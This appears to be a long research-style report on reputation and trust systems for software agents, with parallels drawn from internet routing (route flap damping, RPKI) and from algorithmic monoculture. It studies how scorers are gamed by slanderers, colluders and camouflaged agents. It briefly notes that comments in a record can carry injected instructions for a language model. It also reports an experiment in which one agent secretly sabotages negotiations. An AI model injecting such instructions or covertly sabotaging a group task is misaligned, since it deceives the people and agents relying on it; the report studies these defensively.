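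Suppose the reader wants to limit the total damage from up to 100 fake raters to 1 unit of prediction error. Each rater starts with an allowance of 0.01, and the method scales down its influence so that it can't do more harm than that. If its ratings improve the predictions by 0.05, its allowance grows to 0.06, and if they make the predictions worse, the allowance shrinks. A fake rater can therefore do serious harm only after it has done almost as much good. The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating, so it doesn't rule out a rating designed to mislead the scorer about later ones.

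Honest raters start with the same tiny influence as fake ones, so the method ignores much of what they know until they have proved themselves. Resnick and Sami showed that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*), where *n* is the number of fake raters and *c* is the damage the reader will tolerate, and that any method with the same guarantee must lose an amount that grows at this rate in the worst case. An informed rater and one who guesses at random look alike until both have rated many things, so a scorer that limits the guesser's influence must also limit the informed rater's.

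The loss grows slowly with the number of fake raters. With *c* at 1, preparing for a million instead of a thousand only doubles it. But the loss has no upper limit, so a scorer that must withstand unlimited fakes has to ignore honest raters completely. The loss falls on readers, who get worse predictions, and on targets rated only by people who seldom rate anything.

Charging for identities reduces this loss by limiting how many fakes an attacker can afford. With $1,000, an attacker can create 100,000 identities at one cent each but only 1,000 at a dollar each. If *c* is 1, the logarithm falls from 11.5 to 6.9, so Resnick and Sami's limit on the information lost from each honest rater falls by 40%. Newcomers pay the extra 99 cents, although it is readers who benefit from the better predictions.

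## How do trust systems shut out honest agents?

Defences against manipulation also exclude some honest agents. *False-positive exclusion* means refusing to deal with an honest agent because a scorer wrongly marks it as untrustworthy. When malicious agents are rare, even a fairly accurate scorer can exclude more honest agents than malicious ones.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 agents are malicious, and a scorer catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It excludes 180 malicious agents and 490 honest ones, so 73% of the agents it excludes are honest. If 2,000 of the agents were malicious, the same scorer would exclude 1,800 malicious agents and 400 honest ones, so only 18% of the excluded agents would be honest. The share of exclusions that are mistakes therefore depends on how common malicious agents are as well as on the scorer's error rates, and nobody knows how common they are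 in a new registry.

Catching more malicious agents barely lowers the share of excluded agents that are honest. In the first case, a scorer that caught all 200 malicious agents would still exclude 490 honest ones, or 71% of all the agents it excluded. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would lower the honest share to 35%.

Refusing to deal with a flagged agent can be right even when that agent is probably honest. A flag raises the chance that an agent is malicious from 2% to 27%, which leaves a 73% chance that it is honest. If honest agents always deliver and malicious ones never do, a reader of the evidence that stands to gain 1 or lose 9 should refuse, because it needs a 90% chance of success to break even. A reader that stands to gain or lose equal amounts needs only 50%, so it should deal with the flagged agent.

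### How honest agents get bad scores

Trust systems shut out many honest agents because their records are short. Suppose honest agents succeed in 95% of their deals, and a reader requires a Beta mean of at least 0.8. After five deals, a single failure lowers the mean to 0.71, and 23% of these agents will have failed at least once. After 20 deals, it takes four failures to fall below 0.8, and only 1.6% will have had four or more. Readers also reject some newcomers that have never failed, because a cheat can return under a new name.

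Slander can do the same damage to a long record. If an agent satisfies every customer but a fifth of its ratings are false zeros, its mean rating settles at 0.8. If the share of false zeros is any higher, this reader refuses the agent.

Trust systems can also penalise an agent for what its neighbours do. Internet providers that are short of addresses often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, compared such shared addresses with others on the network of Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company. On average, automated programs sent 7% of requests from shared addresses and 13.1% of requests from the rest. Yet Cloudflare's customers restricted traffic from the shared addresses three times as often, probably because many ordinary users together look like one very busy user. Address sharing is most common in poorer regions,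 so these restrictions mostly affect people there. The funding test for Sybil identities in the agent registries has a similar weakness, because honest users of one platform may share a first funder.

A trust system can shut out an honest agent by mistakenly counting another agent's bad ratings against it. Cairn, the shared rating service that Chard and colleagues built, combines the ratings for slightly different web addresses of the same service. Such a rule can count one service's failures against a reliable one if it merges too many addresses, and if it merges too few, each address has only a short record.

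Finally, an agent's record may still show a fault that its developer has fixed. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents played a series of games with a partner whose wrong answers the researchers had scripted. Two wrong answers in a row made the agents more suspicious, and for longer, than two spread apart, even though the second of the spread-out errors was more recent. This reaction penalizes an honest agent whose failures all came from one outage.

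### Why the errors persist

A reader that refuses an agent never finds out how the agent would have behaved, so it can't discover that it has refused a good one. Suppose a reader relies on its own dealings and keeps hiring an agent as long as its Beta mean is at least 0.5. A good agent, which succeeds 95% of the time, has a 5% chance of failing its first deal. That lowers its mean to 0.33, and the reader never hires it again. Including later unlucky runs, the chance that the reader eventually drops the good agent is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. An agent that succeeds only 30% of the time may be lucky at first, but the reader sees more of its failures as it keeps hiring it, and is certain to drop it eventually.

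*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Denrell showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect can occur even when the reader doesn't refuse the agent outright. Suppose ten deals have left one reader's estimate of an agent 0.2 too low and another's 0.2 too high. The first reader then tries only five more deals, while the second tries twenty. If the new deals reflect the agent's true quality, the first estimate is still 0.13 too low but the second is only 0.07 too high, so their average, which was correct after the first ten deals, is now too low.

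Public ratings show the same pattern. *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* analysed more than 80 million online ratings and found that highly rated items attracted more new ratings than poorly rated ones. In simulations, this pushed average ratings below true quality, especially for items with few ratings.

A shared record should weaken the effect, because other readers can still deal with the agent and rate it after one refuses. But if every reader uses the same scorer and threshold, they will all refuse the agent at the same time.

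### What happened in the Cairn simulation

Cairn's scorer discounts old ratings and adds an extra pull towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. Ratings lose half their weight every three days. If the remaining weight equals that of n new ratings, the confidence value for the score is n / (n + k). With the usual k of 3, a single new rating of 0 lowers a new agent's Beta mean to 0.33 but its final score only to 0.458.

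Chard and colleagues tested how the scorer handles dishonesty by simulating agents that choose a partner, give it a task and rate the result. They used six kinds of agent, set k to 5 and averaged the results over 100 runs with different random seeds.

| Behaviour | Answers to tasks | Ratings of others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | always correct | truthful |
| Faulty | correct with a fixed probability | truthful |
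| Persistent liar | always wrong | truthful |
| Slanderer | always wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | correct only for its own ring | 1 inside the ring, 0 outside |
| Camouflaged | correct at first, then always wrong | truthful |

On average, the faulty agents' final scores were within 0.017 of their actual success rates. The scorer detected 95% of the camouflaged agents by the end of the simulation, and the rest when the simulation ran longer.

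How well the trust system caught liars depended on how agents chose their partners. Chard and colleagues measured this with F1, a score that combines the share of liars caught with the share of flags that are correct and equals 1 when both are 100%.

| Choice of partner | F1 for detecting liars |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to score | 0.94 |
| Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

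If every flag had been correct, an F1 of 0.07 would mean the scorer caught fewer than 4% of the liars. The hard filter stopped sending the liars work, so nobody gathered the evidence needed to flag them. Liars without work can't cheat anyone, so the low score is less alarming than it sounds.

The 0.07 figure is for missed liars, so applying it to wrongly refused honest agents is an inference. The mechanism is the same, though, and the consequences are worse for honest agents. If a few false ratings push an honest agent's score below 0.5, the score climbs back towards 0.5 as those ratings fade, but it can't pass 0.5 without new praise. Meanwhile, the agent's confidence falls towards zero, so the filter never lets it back in. Even an agent in good standing can lose enough confidence to be shut out while idle. With ratings worth 20 in total and a three-day half-life, its confidence falls to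 0.2 after twelve idle days, and after that the filter refuses it.

When agents choose partners in proportion to their scores, an agent with a low score can still be chosen and regain trust. In the simulation, camouflaged agents got little work once the scorer had flagged them. As their bad ratings faded, other agents tried them again, and the scorer flagged them again. An honest agent that had been wrongly flagged could get another chance in the same way and then keep getting work.

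Slander caused almost no false positives while slanderers were a minority, but as they approached half of the raters, the scorer flagged nearly every honest agent. This sudden change is to be expected from a scorer that ignores who wrote each rating. An honest agent with equal numbers of truthful 1s and false 0s has a mean rating of exactly 0.5, so a few more 0s put it below a cut-off of 0.5. A reader with a threshold of 0.8 would start rejecting honest agents at a much lower share of slanderers.

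### Do different scorers make different mistakes?

An honest agent that one reader wrongly refuses can look for work elsewhere, provided other readers don't make the same mistake. Diversity among readers makes it more likely that at least one will refuse an honest agent, but much less likely that all of them will. If five readers each refuse 5% of honest agents and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one refuses a particular honest agent is 23%, and the chance that all five do is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If all five use the same model and so make the same errors, both chances are 5%.

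Using several independent scorers also helps malicious agents. If each scorer catches 90% of them, a malicious agent has a 10% chance of getting past a single shared scorer and a 41% chance of getting past at least one of five independent ones.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared scorer can also hurt the parties who use it. In its model, two firms take turns hiring from the same candidates, and each can use its own ranking or a more accurate one from a common supplier. Under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, each firm can do best by using the common ranking, even though the two would make better hires overall if neither used it. The firm that chooses second gets the next name on the same flawed list, whereas its own ranking would have added an independent judgment.

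*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines the danger to the people being judged. Its measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If five readers used the same model and it erred 5% of the time, this ratio would be 0.05/0.05⁵, or 160,000. In the paper's experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, although the error rates were almost identical. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects. For images, models that shared one had less overlap in their failures than models trained from scratch.

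Later tests suggest that buying from different suppliers doesn't make errors independent. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems from competing companies. On one set of spoken commands, three systems had error rates of 1.9%, 2.5% and 8.1%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misunderstood about 0.004% of the commands, but they all misunderstood 1%. Across all the data sets, cases that every system got wrong made up 27% of the errors an improving system could have fixed but only 10% of those it did fix.

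Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms' choices of applicants had been independent. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten language models before and after the later training that makes them more useful. That training improved their choice of applicants but raised the share excluded by all ten from 5.6% to 17.3%. Changing the type of model may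 not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised judging models.

The closest parallel to a shared record comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about four million applications screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played a set of online games, and the company reused their results for 330 days, mostly with a different model for each job. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, the models rejected 4% every time, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. But every applicant in the sample would have passed at least 11% of the models.

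Rejections in hiring aren't necessarily mistakes, and some of the agreement may reflect real differences between applicants. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) also object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Diverse algorithms get more people hired only if each firm accepts everyone above a fixed score. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of hiring.

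Trust decisions often use a fixed cutoff score, so diversity among readers should increase the number of agents that at least one reader will accept. Diversity won't create more jobs for those agents, but when a wrongly refused agent does get a job, the job produces a rating that other readers can use to correct their own scores.

Scorers that use the same record are unlikely to make independent errors, because a false rating affects them all. Suppose 1% of honest agents have records so misleading that every scorer refuses them, and the scorers' other errors are independent. Each scorer could still have an error rate of 5%. But every scorer would refuse about 98 of the 9,800 honest agents in the opening example, and adding more scorers of the same quality wouldn't help them.

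### Ways to let honest agents back in

Every remedy for wrongful exclusion also gives bad agents another chance. Denrell and March found this trade-off in learning generally, where slower or less exact learning reduces the bias against options that start badly but also makes people stay longer with options that really are bad.

Trial deals supply the missing evidence. If readers offered each of the 670 excluded agents one job with a dollar at risk, the 180 malicious ones could steal at most $180, and the 490 honest ones could start to repair their records. But a malicious agent can behave well in the trial and cheat later. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that agents can inflate their reputations by taking only simple, low-risk tasks, so success in a trial should count for little when much more is at stake. Somebody also has to pay for the trials, and because the results are public, a reader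 may prefer to wait for others to run them.

Appeals can remove many errors if the examiners are good. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) simulates a system whose automatic checks lower the ranking of 7% of honest accounts. About 5% of honest accounts drop far enough to go to a human examiner, and 0.5% are wrongly penalized, assuming examiners clear 90% of the honest accounts they review. At the same rate, the number of honest agents excluded in the opening example would fall from 490 to 49. If the examiners also upheld every correct refusal, the honest share of excluded agents would drop from 73% to 21%. That would take 670 examinations, and an open registry has no obvious authority to carry them out. A slow process also gives honest agents a reason to start again under a new name. In the publishing simulation, 23% of honest accounts would have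 ranked higher if they had started again.

Checking complaints before acting on them may take less effort. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a complaint raises the accused agent's suspicion score based on the complainant's past reliability, and the system investigates only when the total passes a threshold. Slander then leads to an investigation instead of an exclusion. A slanderer could keep some influence by filing one valid complaint for every two false ones, so a stricter version penalises a false complaint more than it rewards a valid one. By the paper's analysis, anyone who files both kinds then loses influence, whatever the proportions. This seems to include an honest complainant who is sometimes wrong.

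Letting bad marks expire helps agents that have improved or were slandered, but it also reduces the penalty for cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation deters less when an agent can return to business quickly after misconduct and no identifiable owner suffers for it. The agent in the earlier example earns a dollar from each honest deal and would lose $19 through permanent exclusion. If readers take it back after it has missed ten deals, exclusion costs it only about $7.60, so it profits from any larger theft. In Cairn, ten ratings of 0 give a new agent a score of 0.18, which recovers to 0.44 after nine days without new ratings, whether the agent cheated ten customers or ten slanderers lied. Good marks fade too, and *Deliberative Curation* warns that if they fade too fast, honest agents that pause their work lose the standing they earned.

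Reporting confidence alongside the score at least separates unknown agents from bad ones. In Cairn, a new agent with a single rating of 0 scores 0.458 with a confidence of 0.25, while an agent with hundreds of recent mixed ratings could have the same score with a confidence near 1. The first deserves a trial much more than the second. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011), a review of trust models, lists only 6 of 25 as reporting how reliable their scores are. Reporting confidence helps only if readers respond to low confidence by seeking more evidence. Cairn itself doesn't recommend agents with a confidence below 0.3, even though they most need new ratings.

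## What does internet routing show about many networks judging shared announcements?

The internet's tens of thousands of independent networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another where to send traffic, and networks have been judging strangers' claims this way for decades. A network announces to its neighbours that it can reach a certain range of addresses. A neighbour that uses the route may add its own number to the announcement and pass it on, so the announcement lists the networks it has come through. The first of these is the origin, where the addresses should be. A network that receives several routes to the same range chooses one by its own rules, usually based on contracts and path length.

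BGP has no built-in check that an origin has the right to the addresses it announces. If a network announces someone else's range, by mistake or on purpose, networks that accept the announcement may send it traffic meant for the rightful holder.

The networks have no common record of these announcements. Each network receives only the routes that its neighbours have chosen for themselves and passed on, so two networks can disagree about a route because one of them never received it. Public collectors such as the University of Oregon's RouteViews gather announcements from many networks but miss some. Networks later gained a shared record of signed statements about who may announce which addresses.

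### A penalty that fades

A faulty link can make a route disappear and return repeatedly, and each change makes routers elsewhere recompute their routes. In the mid-1990s, engineers introduced route flap damping, which temporarily ignores a route that changes too often. It works like a scorer with forgetting, except that it counts only negative evidence. For each neighbour and address range, a router keeps a penalty that rises with every change and halves every 15 minutes. If the penalty passes a threshold, the router blocks the route until the penalty falls to 750. A route with a penalty of 3,000 therefore stays blocked for two half-lives, or 30 minutes, if it doesn't change again.

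Manufacturers never agreed on the settings. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, list the defaults for Cisco and Juniper routers:

| | Cisco | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty when a route disappears | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Penalty when it returns | 0 | 1,000 |
| Penalty when its path changes | 500 | 500 |
| Threshold for blocking | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Which router is stricter depends on the kind of change, even though Cisco's threshold is lower than Juniper's. Suppose a route disappears, returns, disappears again and returns again, with a minute between changes. The Cisco router counts only the two disappearances. Its penalty peaks at about 1,910, so it keeps the route. The Juniper router counts all four changes, reaches about 3,740 and blocks the route for some 35 minutes. Now suppose the route never disappears but changes its path five times, half a minute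 apart. The penalty reaches about 2,390 on both routers, so the Cisco router blocks the route and the Juniper router, with its higher threshold, keeps it.

Such differences can send traffic over the wrong path. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) describes a provider with a main path and a backup path, where routers on the backup path are more lenient about flapping. After a customer's route flaps, traffic may arrive over the backup even though the main path is working, and the cause can be hard for engineers to trace.

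### One failure counted several times

Mao and colleagues' main finding was that damping could block a route that had failed only once. In their example, five networks all connect to one another, but only network 1 connects directly to the destination. An outside network, X, depends on network 5 for its route. When network 1 withdraws its route, network 5 still has stored routes through the other three networks. It can't yet detect that these no longer work, so it tries them one after another, announcing each change to X, until it has none left.

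X receives three path changes and one withdrawal, which add up to almost 2,500 penalty points, enough for a Cisco router to block the route. A Juniper router adds another 1,000 points when the destination comes back, and then blocks the route too. After the destination recovers, X still cannot reach it for at least 15 minutes.

In simulations with larger groups of networks, the delay reached an hour, the longest block the settings allow. Without damping, the route came back in less than 30 seconds. In a simulated fragment of the real internet, damping blocked the route in 11 of 50 runs. Public routing data contained 8,533 sequences of announcements on one day and 6,828 on another that could have set off the same reaction. The pattern was therefore common, but the counts don't measure how many routes routers actually blocked.

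The problem arises because the router counts each message as a separate failure. A destination with many backup routes produces more messages when it fails, so it gets a larger penalty. Mao and colleagues proposed ignoring a run of changes in which each new route is worse than the last, because a search for alternatives produces that pattern. In their simulations this removed the problem, and blocking a route that really was unstable took at most eight extra messages.

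Many operators simply turned damping off. Pelsser and colleagues recommended higher thresholds instead, based on a week of measurements in 2010:

| Threshold | Address ranges blocked | Reduction in routing messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.2% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 11% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 left nine tenths of the previously blocked address ranges unblocked and kept about 40% of the reduction in messages, because 3% of address ranges caused 36% of the messages. Pelsser and colleagues advised operators to use at least 6,000, or 12,000 if they were cautious, but told manufacturers to leave the defaults alone so that existing configurations wouldn't break. The old disagreement therefore persisted among operators who never changed their settings. Higher thresholds also protect only slightly against an attacker who fakes instability to get a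 victim's route blocked.

### Signed statements about who may announce what

Damping judges how stable a route is. Origin validation, which engineers began to standardise in 2012, checks whether its origin has permission to announce the addresses. The holder of an address range publishes a signed statement that names a network allowed to announce it and limits how small a piece that network may announce. Certificates connect each statement to one of five regional registries, which serve as the seed set. A validation program downloads the statements, checks the signatures and gives the network's routers a list of permissions. The routers then sort announcements into three groups, as Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Hop*, explain:

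- An announcement is valid if a statement covers its addresses and permits both the origin and the size of the range.
- It is invalid if at least one statement covers the addresses but none permits the announcement.
- It is "not found" if no statement covers the addresses.

A mistaken statement can therefore do more harm than no statement. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes how North Korea misconfigured a statement for its four address ranges and cut its small internet off from the rest of the world.

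### Programs that disagree about the same statements

Checking signatures leaves little room for opinion, so validation programs should all produce the same list. Mirdita, Schulmann and colleagues (2023), in *The CURE to Vulnerabilities in RPKI Validation*, started four of them simultaneously on 27 June 2023. The program rpki-client produced 441,777 entries, Routinator 441,770, Fort 435,002 and OctoRPKI 434,074. Fort had discarded 6,405 address ranges, most of them Amazon's, because their certificates contained an organisation name and the standard didn't make clear whether that was allowed. Without entries for those ranges, a router relying on Fort could not recognise a hijacker's announcement of the same addresses as invalid. Amazon could only have noticed this by testing Fort.

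The small gap between the top two programs also understated their disagreement. Routinator accepted statements from some large providers that rpki-client rejected, so their lists differed by more than seven entries.

Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Drafts*, used specially made test files to find 61 inconsistencies among three of these programs. They traced 23 to flaws in the standards and 38 to programs that ignored clear rules. In one test, Fort read a network number as 255, while the other two read the same byte as −1 and rejected the statement. Such cases were rare in real data, where the researchers found only two lasting differences in January 2025, one affecting 11 entries and the other up to five. Most other differences were brief and arose because the programs downloaded the data at slightly different times. Internet providers also take from a few minutes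 to an hour to react to new statements, according to the Internet Society's *Unpacking the Bottlenecks in Relying Party Software Synchronization Delays* (2025).

Sometimes the programs gave the same results because none of them enforced the required file encoding. Strict enforcement would have removed protection from 1,952 address ranges.

About 72% of validating networks use Routinator. This limits disagreement, but one bug can affect most of them. Mirdita and colleagues found that a single malicious data source could crash every copy of Routinator then in use. Unless somebody restarted the program, routers would discard their lists after six minutes to two hours, depending on the make, and stop checking origins.

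### What networks do with an invalid route

A network that finds an announcement invalid may reject it, use it only as a last resort or treat it like any other. In June 2026, Tian and colleagues sent test traffic over IPv6, the newer kind of internet address, from 1,653 networks towards address ranges with invalid announcements. Traffic from 99.4% of the networks went towards an invalid origin in at least one case.

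The networks seem to consider more than the label. For some invalid announcements, the researchers found an innocent explanation, such as an origin that belonged to the same organisation as the permitted one. When there was no other route to the addresses, an average of 30% of networks sent traffic towards the invalid origin if it had such an explanation, and 10% did if it had none. When there was another route, both figures were below 5%. Operators may be accepting invalid routes that are probably honest when rejecting them would cut off a destination, though the study couldn't observe their reasons.

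Rejecting an invalid route also doesn't guarantee that traffic will avoid it. In one case, an Ecuadorian network had a valid announcement for a large address range, while its provider had an invalid one for a small part of that range. RouteViews showed the valid route across 259 networks and the invalid one across 55. But one of those 55 was Telecom Italia Sparkle, a major carrier, and routers always prefer the route to the smaller range. Traffic that started on the valid route reached Sparkle, which forwarded it towards the invalid origin. In this and two similar cases, between 53% and 65% of the test traffic went to the invalid origin and at most 12% to the valid one.

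### Honest mistakes and partial adoption

Most invalid announcements appear to be mistakes. Li, Wan and Chung examined 6,802 invalid address ranges and attributed 96.9% of them to misconfigured statements, often because someone had leased the addresses or bought a transit service without updating the statements. Li reports in *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* that the numbers have not meaningfully declined. According to a summary by Noction (2026), a company that sells routing software, the study found that 3.1% of the tested ranges became unreachable from at least one place and 18.5% had their traffic rerouted. Rerouting added more than a tenth of a second of delay in about two fifths of those cases.

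This doesn't mean that 97% of what the filter achieves is harmful. A count on any one day will consist mostly of mistakes, because a misconfiguration can remain in the data for months, while a hijack may be over in an hour. The count also can't include attacks that people decided not to attempt because they expected the route to be rejected.

By late July 2026, signed statements covered 67% of announced address ranges, according to Hurricane Electric figures in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026). Kentik found that coverage in China had risen from 4% to 81% since April. Fewer networks check the statements than publish them. About 30% check them, according to Jacobsen and colleagues, but these include many of the largest carriers, and Kentik found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. Partial adoption therefore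 protects many networks that don't check the statements themselves.

An announcement can pass origin validation and still be false, because origin validation doesn't check the path. An attacker can invent a path that ends at the permitted origin. Networks can now publish signed lists of their providers, which make some invented paths detectable, but only about 2.5% of networks had done so by July.

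### A reputation score for whole networks

A network can use addresses it legitimately holds for crime. *ASwatch* (Konte, Perdisci and Feamster, 2015) describes a reputation system for finding networks devoted to hosting criminal services, based on signs of evasion in their routing, such as short-lived routes. An abstract published by FORTH, a Greek research centre, gives a detection rate of up to 93% with 5% false positives. CIRCL's *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper* (2015) reports that ASwatch detected about 72% of the malicious networks over nearly three years, compared with 34% for a system that relied on evidence from traffic.

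Those error rates are too high for automatic blocking. If 100 of 50,000 networks were malicious, ASwatch would flag at most 93 of them along with about 2,500 honest ones. Konte and colleagues intended it to complement other defences, and a flag is a reasonable basis for investigating a network. Criminals can also rent space inside a respectable network, where a score for the whole network would either miss them or count against their neighbours.

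### What carries over to software agents

Origin validation produces little lasting disagreement because it concerns a narrow question that the address holder has the authority to answer. Agent registries could use signed statements in the same way to establish who operates an agent or which payment address belongs to it. Nobody has the authority to certify that an agent's translations are good, so readers would still have to judge that from ratings. Open agent registries also lack central authorities like the five regional registries.

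Agents could easily repeat the mistake of counting one failure several times. If a payment service breaks down for an hour and twenty customers complain about the same translation agent, a Beta scorer counts twenty failures. Ratings that identify the incident would let a scorer count it once, although a scorer that merges complaints too readily could hide twenty separate thefts. Operators can look for such errors by running a new scorer for a while without acting on its scores. Pelsser and colleagues suggest this for damping, and APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) recommends it for origin validation.

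Damping restores a blocked route automatically after half an hour, which is harder to do with agents. A router still receives news of a route while blocking it, so half an hour without changes is evidence that the route has settled down, but an agent that nobody hires produces no such evidence.

An agent can divert delegated work much as Sparkle diverted traffic. A reader may refuse to deal with one agent and hire a more reputable one, which then passes the job and the reader's data to the agent the reader refused. To prevent this, the reader would have to set conditions on whom its partners may hire and have a way to check that they comply.

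## How do language-model agents judge reputation?

Routers, Beta scorers and EigenTrust all apply rules that somebody wrote down. An AI agent can instead give the record to its language model with an instruction such as "decide whether to hire this translator". The model can then use comments as well as numbers. A comment might show, for instance, that a rating of 10 out of 100 came from a customer who liked the translation but thought it too expensive.

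Disagreements are harder to trace when a language model judges reputation, because there is no published formula that anyone can use to recompute the result. The model's judgment may change when the same entries come in a different order, or even when the input is identical. Anyone who can write a comment in the record can also try to insert instructions for the model.

### Rating comments on Moltbook

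Chard and colleagues, who built the rating service Cairn, tested a language model as a rater on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They had Gemma-4-31B rate about three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters, 14,966 comments in all, on a written scale from 0 to 1. About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65 and 10% averaged below 0.35. The low scorers were mostly careless rather than malicious. They averaged 0.73 for good faith but only 0.23 for reasoning, and the model's most common criticisms of them were low effort and self-promotion.

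The model's ratings were almost unrelated to karma, Moltbook's own measure of standing (r = 0.02). Median karma was 117 in one of the two groups and 116 in the other. Chard and colleagues conclude that karma measures popularity and carries almost no information about trustworthiness. The ratings clearly measure something different from karma, but this doesn't show that they are a good guide to trustworthiness. A well-argued comment is weak evidence that its author will deliver a good translation, and nobody checked whether the highly rated agents did reliable work afterwards.

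A second model, Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the same comments and agreed closely with the first overall (r = 0.85). The two agreed almost completely on very good and very bad comments. On mixed comments, with ratings near 0.5, they differed by an average of 0.23, so a comment that got 0.5 from one model might get 0.27 or 0.73 from the other. Two readers with a cut-off in the middle of the scale could therefore disagree often about mediocre agents, despite the high overall correlation.

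Cairn's formula gives these ratings very little influence. Each rating got half weight because the model had only read the comments and had not used the agents' services. Three such ratings can move an agent's score from 0.5 only as far as 0.43 or 0.57, so a reader that required 0.8 would have refused all 5,000 agents.

A model also has to find the relevant entries before it can weigh them. Cairn lets an agent describe a task and then searches the written reasons behind past ratings for similar wording. Chard and colleagues tested this on 894 tasks from Cairn's log by checking whether the search returned the tool or data source the agent had used. It was among the top five results 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative and 72% of the time otherwise. They think this is because failure reports read less like descriptions of the task. An agent that relies on the search may therefore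 miss the warnings it most needs.

### The same method suits one model and not another

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* had five language-model agents negotiate 20 deals in a row, while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, the agents read the whole public transcript and scored one another in one of three ways. Some counted good and bad acts, and a Beta formula turned the counts into a score. Others filled in a fixed checklist, which included how often an agent had cast a deciding vote against a deal. The rest chose their own criteria.

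When the models used their own criteria, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the saboteur its lowest score about 98% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 75% to 89% of the time. When they used the checklist, Gemini did so about 75% of the time and Grok 96%. The Beta formula came second for both models, at 90% to 95%, so it is the safest choice for somebody who doesn't know which method suits their model.

Most of Gemini's mistakes with the checklist were about honest agents. When it distrusted the agent proposing a deal, that agent was the saboteur less than a third of the time. Most of the other proposers it distrusted were honest agents that bargained hard.

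Agents given accurate trust scores but no advice on how to use them did not reach significantly more agreements than agents with no scores. When Grok agents received the same scores with instructions for using them, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points in the setting with only one hard bargainer. Two agents with the same model and the same scores can therefore reach different verdicts if their owners write different instructions.

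Some of these differences come from the transcripts rather than from how the models read them. In most runs all five agents used the same model, so each model judged transcripts that its own copies had produced. In the runs that mixed the two models, a Grok saboteur was harder to detect than a Gemini one.

*Trust Between AI Agents* compared models more fairly, because the partner's wrong answers followed the same script for all six. An agent could pay a coin to check its partner's work, so fewer checks meant more trust. With a partner that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game without memory of earlier games and 1.3 with it. GPT-5.1 dropped from 2.8 to 0.4, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7.

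The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After the partner made one early mistake, GPT-5.1 spent 48% of its checks on that partner, up from 7%. Opus spent about a quarter of its checks on the partner, as it had before, and rechecked teammates that had never been wrong. Each condition ran only five or ten times. Each model also played its own games, with only the partner scripted, so the six models didn't see identical histories.

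Models also differ in how much weight they give a seller's ratings, price and delivery time, as *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found when it had them choose among Amazon sellers. Telling a model to value fast delivery raised its rate of choosing the faster seller from 53.9% to 69.3%.

Descriptions can influence a model even when they shouldn't matter. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents were told that all their potential partners were equally capable, but the partners' described personalities still strongly affected which one they chose. But not every difference in wording affects a model's judgment. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), which used games where players have to work out who is deceiving them, models could tell when a speaker had a narrower range of language, but any drop in their trust was at most 0.03 points on a ten-point scale.

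### Reputation in groups of agents

In several experiments, language models have written reputation records as well as read them. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) put 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini into three situations in which each could gain by letting the others down. After each encounter, an agent described its partner in words and gave it a score from −1 to 1. It could also gossip about the partner and refuse to meet it again. The table shows how often agents cooperated by the end.

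| | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving energy | Investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
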